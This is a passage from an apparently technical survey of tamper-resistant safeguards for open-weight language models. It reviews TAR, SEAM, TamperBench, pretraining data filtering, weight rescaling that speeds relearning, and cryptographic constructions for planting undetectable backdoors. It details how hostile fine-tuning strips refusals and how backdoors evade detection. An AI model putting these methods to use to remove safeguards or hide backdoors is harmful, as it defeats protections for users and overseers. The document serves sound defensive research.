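Mistaken refusals raise a similar problem, because developers repair them with more training, as Xue and colleagues did. If a developer first makes refusal resist further training, the mistaken refusals may resist repair as well. Nobody seems to have measured this. Whether it happens probably depends on what the protected training rewards. Sabbaghi and colleagues included harmless prompts and gave refusals of them a low reward. Because FRPO gives extra weight to the worst responses, it also trained strongly against those refusals,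 and its models scored slightly better on harmless prompts than the GRPO models did. A method that protects refusals without using harmless examples would not correct the mistaken ones in this way.

The order of work also matters, because making refusals harder to remove can make mistakes harder to fix. A developer can look for backdoors and correct over-refusal before taking that step, and keep a private copy of the model from before it. If someone finds a mistake later, the developer can correct the private copy and repeat the step. People who have only the released weights can't do this, so they have to correct the model that was made resistant to change.

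## How well do tamper-resistant safeguards hold, and can resistance be guaranteed?

Researchers who design tamper-resistant safeguards often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. In tests by other researchers, however, the best result was resistance to several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, according to Casper and colleagues. A step is one update of the weights and can use several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* had already cautioned in 2024 against relying too heavily on these methods.

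### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the main example of a safeguard trained against imitation attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then run two nested loops. The inner loop copies the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would. The outer loop measures how safe the attacked copy still is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will be safer. The training minimises

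λ₁ · (average of L_safe(attack(θ)) over simulated attacks) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_safe is low when the attacked model still behaves safely. L_keep preserves the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text, and the two λs set the balance between these terms.

Calculating exactly how a change in the weights θ would alter the result of a whole fine-tuning run takes too much computation. TAR therefore treats each attack as adding a fixed shift s that doesn't depend on θ, so attack(θ) = θ + s, and uses the gradient at the attacked weights in place of the gradient at the original ones. This approximation ignores that changing θ also changes the updates the attack makes.

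The choice of L_safe matters a great deal. Earlier work maximised the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps of an attack, but the loss then fell quickly. A developer who tested only a short attack would have thought the defence worked. For dangerous knowledge, they instead maximised the uncertainty of the attacked model's predictions, which eventually stopped the simulated attacker throughout its run. For refusal, they used a loss that rewards preferring refusals to harmful answers.

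They tested the first version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous, and guessing scores 25%. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over as many as 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Best other method, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
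|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR kept accuracy close to random guessing, while the other methods lost most of their effect. But it lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 points, and it was less resistant to fine-tuning with low-rank adapters and to some attacks that differed from the simulated ones.

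For refusal, the gain was much smaller. After five fine-tuning attacks, hostile prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the same model with ordinary refusal training. They succeeded 84.8% of the time against a version with Circuit Breakers, although Circuit Breakers had outlasted HARC in Chua and colleagues' tests. TAR also lowered a conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

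The results may differ because an attacker who removes refusal can immediately use everything the model knows, while an attacker facing a model that can't answer questions about a subject has to restore that ability. TAR's success at restricting knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of training can protect refusal.

### A model that breaks when someone misuses it

A developer can also try to make hostile fine-tuning destroy the abilities that the attacker wants. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, call their method SEAM. (Selective Amnesia, the backdoor-removal method, has the same acronym but is unrelated.)

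SEAM relies on the estimate that Zhan and colleagues used for backdoors, which is that a training step on one task raises the loss on another when their gradients point in opposite directions. Its first loss term minimises the cosine similarity between the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers, so that they oppose each other. Every training step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. A second term raises the initial loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model's ordinary abilities. A third term trains the model to refuse.

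The training has to change a gradient, which normally means calculating second derivatives, and these require too much computation for a large model. Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing gradients at nearby weight settings.

With the defence, Llama-2-7B scored 50.8% on a set of general tests, compared with 51.6% without it, and the defended model could still learn ordinary tasks. In one experiment, the attacks used different categories of harm from those used to train the defence. The table gives the harmfulness and general test scores in per cent.

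| Strength of the attack | Undefended: harm / utility | SEAM: harm / utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 / 51.6 | 3.8 / 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 / 51.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 / 50.2 | 1.5 / 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 / 49.1 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 / 48.8 | 0.0 / 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

The undefended model became harmful and kept nearly all its utility, while the SEAM model lost up to half. The weakest attack was the exception, since it narrowly succeeded by the standard of Wang and colleagues, who count a model as compromised if its harm score exceeds 10% and its utility stays above 30%.

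This resembles how an entangled watermark protects ownership, since an attacker who undoes the safeguard also loses something they want. But in SEAM the damage depends on the path an attack takes through the space of weights, and the estimate covers only one small step along that path. SEAM's developers tested it against several attacks designed with the defence in mind, and it withstood them. They leave open whether a better-designed attack could preserve the model's abilities, and whether the method works on very large models.

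A safeguard built to withstand fine-tuning can also fail against other kinds of change, so *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls fine-tuning alone an incomplete test of tamper resistance.

### What happened in a common test

Developers of these defences mostly choose their own attacks and metrics, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two used benign fine-tuning, six used hostile fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal representations while it was running. The models had up to 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences.

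For each model and attack pair, the team tried 40 configurations. They kept the most harmful result from the configurations that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, by no more than a tenth. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

All 21 models had worst-case harm scores above 0.74. The table compares the undefended model with the defended versions that showed some benefit.

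| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average harm after benign fine-tuning | Worst-case harm | MMLU-Pro before any tampering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.35 | 0.88 | About 45 |
| CRL, which trains harmful and harmless representations apart | 0.26 | 0.87 | About 45 |
| TAR | – | 0.76 | About 18 |

CRL therefore gave some protection against accidental removal with little loss of capability, but almost none against deliberate removal. TAR reduced worst-case harm, consistent with the modest gain Tamirisa and colleagues measured for refusal, but it reduced capability much more than their conversation score had led us to expect. About 8 points of the fall in MMLU-Pro came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Because specific and convincing answers get higher harm scores, part of TAR's apparent protection may come from the model being less capable.

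Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left harm scores within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. SDD's failure is a reason to be cautious about SEAM, which the team did not test, because both aim to make a model give poor answers after harmful training. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and average harm after hostile changes was still at least 0.70. The rebuilt TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

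Some defences worked against a much weaker attack. After the team tuned Booster's settings, it reduced harm from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and a version of TAR reduced harm from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, harm was at least 0.82 in every case. The defences can therefore make an attacker work harder, but not by enough to matter to someone who has the weights and can keep trying.

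In a small follow-up, larger models were no safer. Under one kind of hostile fine-tuning, the harm score reached 0.93 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.83 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also limit what a model can do once it stops refusing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. A quick search first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list. The stricter version of the filter, which also used less computing, discarded all of these documents, about 8% of the pretraining text. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the models.

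The filtered models knew little about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When fine-tuned on text about these threats, the filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of this comparison because it requires a lot of computation and is hard to get working reliably, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

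A filtered model can also serve as the control in a relearning test for harmful ability, because an attacker has to train new knowledge into it instead of recovering knowledge it already contains.

Filtering does not make refusal itself more durable. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can build lasting safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a simple tendency, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. They also cite a test in which a form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. O'Brien's models had no chat training, so they had no trained refusals to lose. The benefit of filtering for an open-weight developer is that losing the refusals would do less harm.

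Filtering also has a serious weakness, because models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. Circuit Breakers helped with this at first, but no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with outside information.

The ten-thousand-step attack probably cost only about $200, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each step costs more in a larger model, but its author knew of no rigorous study of whether larger models also take more steps to attack.

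### The same model with different weights

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the evidence for filtering. The researchers altered the released models' weights without changing any output, and found that this affected how quickly the models learned the filtered-out subject.

A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose its output is a · b · x, and further training should raise the product ab from 0.01 to 1. The weights could be a = b = 0.1, or a = 1 and b = 0.01. Both versions give the same output for every x. With a squared loss at x = 1, one small step of size η changes the product by about

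Δ(ab) ≈ η (1 − ab)(a² + b²)

With η = 0.1, one step raises the product to about 0.012 in the first version and 0.109 in the second. How fast the product changes is controlled by a² + b², which nobody could determine by testing the model's answers.

Language models allow similar rescaling because they contain pairs of weight matrices that affect the output only through their product. Rosati and colleagues applied this rescaling to O'Brien's filtered and unfiltered models, then fine-tuned them for 293 steps on questions like those in the biology test. The table shows averages over three runs, except for the last column, which shows the median.

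| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) | Steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

Rescaling the filtered model erased its apparent resistance on the training questions. Slowing the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one, even though its training data included the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that safety pretraining may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

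The experiment does not establish that much. On new questions, which test knowledge better, the faster filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, though this difference is uncertain with three runs and 100 questions. The team also did not try to speed up the unfiltered model. An attacker can rescale either model, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. 293 steps are also far fewer than O'Brien's 10,000, so the filtered model might still run into a barrier later, when it had to learn many facts.

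The experiment shows that a difference in relearning speed can come from the scale of the weights instead of from missing knowledge. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues soften their position, limiting their conclusion to these runs and saying that filtering and unlearning can still be useful.

### Why removing information isn't a guarantee

Their theoretical argument is more general. A certificate of tamper resistance would guarantee that any attack of a given kind needs at least a certain number of steps. One might hope to calculate that minimum from how much information about the dangerous subject remains in the model. This is usually measured by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing reveals nothing about another.

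Rescaling keeps the mutual information the same but changes the speed of recovery. Any minimum recovery time based on mutual information alone would therefore have to hold for the version of the model that recovers fastest.

Rosati and colleagues then give an example in which that minimum is a single step. An input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is y = x, and the model computes a · x with a = 0. Its output is always zero, so it contains no information about the correct answer. The squared loss is

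L = ½(a − 1)²

which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One step of size 1 raises a to 1, and the model is then always right. A certificate that depends only on information, and that has to cover every model, can't promise more than one step even when no information remains.

A model can also keep all the information from harmful data but recover the behaviour more slowly. In another of their examples, a single weight starts at zero, learns from one harmful example labelled +1 or −1, and then trains on harmless examples that pull it back towards zero. The sign of the weight still reveals the harmful label, however small the weight becomes. But more harmless examples leave the behaviour weaker at release, so retraining has to move the weight further. In tests on a small language model, recovery generally took longer when the target data came earlier in training.

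The one-step example proves that a universal guarantee is impossible, but it poorly represents a model that lacks a field of knowledge. In the example, the input already contains the answer and only one number is missing, whereas an attacker has to supply many separate facts to a language model that has never read about a subject. A certificate might be possible for a narrower class of models if it also limited how fast an attack can make progress. Rosati and colleagues say that such a limit is what is missing, and they point to other work that offers guarantees under stated assumptions about the attack.

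Their results also show that slow relearning isn't proof of removal, which complicates the relearning test for suppression. They trained a small language model to sort news articles and then removed its ability to tell two of the categories apart. The model took an average of 252 steps to relearn the distinction, compared with 75 for a copy that had never learned it, which would usually be taken as a sign of thorough removal. But in one run, rescaling the cleaned model reduced its recovery time from 280 steps to 25. The comparison with the untrained copy is rough, since that copy was also much worse at the remaining categories and nobody rescaled it.

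### Backdoors with mathematical guarantees

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves stronger results about backdoors, using assumptions from cryptography. It considers a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. The first construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a check to the model that changes its answer whenever the input contains a valid hidden signature. If the signature scheme is secure, a client who can only query the model has no practical way to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

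Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple models that rely on randomly chosen features. The company picks features that look random but contain a secret pattern, and telling them apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The proof does not cover language models trained in the usual way.

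Neither guarantee carries over to refusal, because both depend on a secret, and the trigger for refusal is public. A developer could instead have a model answer dangerous questions only when the user supplies a signature. An adversary couldn't forge the signature, but could still change the weights so that the model answered without one.

Another of their results is closer to what a developer would want. They show how to convert any neural network into a slightly larger one that computes the same function and that gradient descent, the ordinary way of training networks, leaves unchanged. Like Rosati's rescaling, this changes the weights without changing the behaviour, but it stops learning instead of speeding it up. In principle it would preserve a refusal as well as a backdoor. But the guarantee covers only gradient descent, and someone with the weights can change them in other ways. The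 conversion would also prevent honest users from fine-tuning the model, which is one of the main reasons to release weights.

A defender can sometimes get rid of a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the structure of the task to work around it. Suppose the correct answer is always f(x) = 3x, but a backdoored model answers 100 when x is 7. The defender picks a random number r and computes

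f(7) = f(7 + r) − f(r)

With r = 12, the model's answers are 57 and 36, and their difference is the correct answer, 21. Each query looks random on its own, so the defender is unlikely to activate the trigger and doesn't need to know that one exists.

The method requires the model to be right on most inputs and the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Language has no known pattern of this kind, and nobody can work out the right response to one request by subtracting the responses to two random ones. The method also corrects rare exceptions, whereas refusal applies to whole categories of requests. So the proof is not evidence that refusal is easy to remove, just as the proofs about undetectable backdoors are not evidence that it is hard.

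### What a durability test has to specify

No known guarantee covers refusal in a language model, so developers have to rely on tests, and the results depend heavily on the test conditions. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported pre-release tests of hostile fine-tuning.

A report should first name the kinds of change it covers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends testing the full range of changes someone could make to a released model, including fine-tuning, direct edits, pruning, compression and merging with other models. Rosati's results suggest also testing changes that preserve the model's behaviour but make it easier to retrain. The report should also state how hard the testers searched for successful attacks,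 because a safeguard that withstands a fixed list of attacks can fail once someone tunes them.

An attacker's budget is better measured by money, computing time and the difficulty of obtaining data than by training steps alone, and it should include any preparation before training starts. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't spend a large fraction of what it cost to pretrain the model, since that attacker could train a model without safeguards instead. That is a sensible upper limit, but their usual test was only 500 steps.

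Testers also need a utility floor, the minimum capability a modified model must keep for an attack to count. When Hossain and colleagues removed theirs, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, so its high harm score probably overstated the danger. A floor also credits a self-destructive defence when tampering breaks the model. But TamperBench sets the floor relative to each model's own starting score, so the floor is very low if the defence has already damaged the model. Reports should therefore also give the undefended model's utility.

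Finally, testing a claim that a safeguard has removed knowledge or a behaviour requires a relearning control, which is a similar model that never had it. Given Rosati's experiments, testers should compare the fastest-learning version they can find of each model and run the test long enough to catch late failures.

Developers have to do all this before publishing the weights, because they can't recall them afterwards. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the developer of GLM-5.3 first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework also advises developers to report wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

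One useful claim might be that a model gives competent help with no more than 5% of harmful requests after any of eight named kinds of change costing up to $10,000, as long as the model keeps 90% of its original utility. None of the 21 models in TamperBench came close to that standard.
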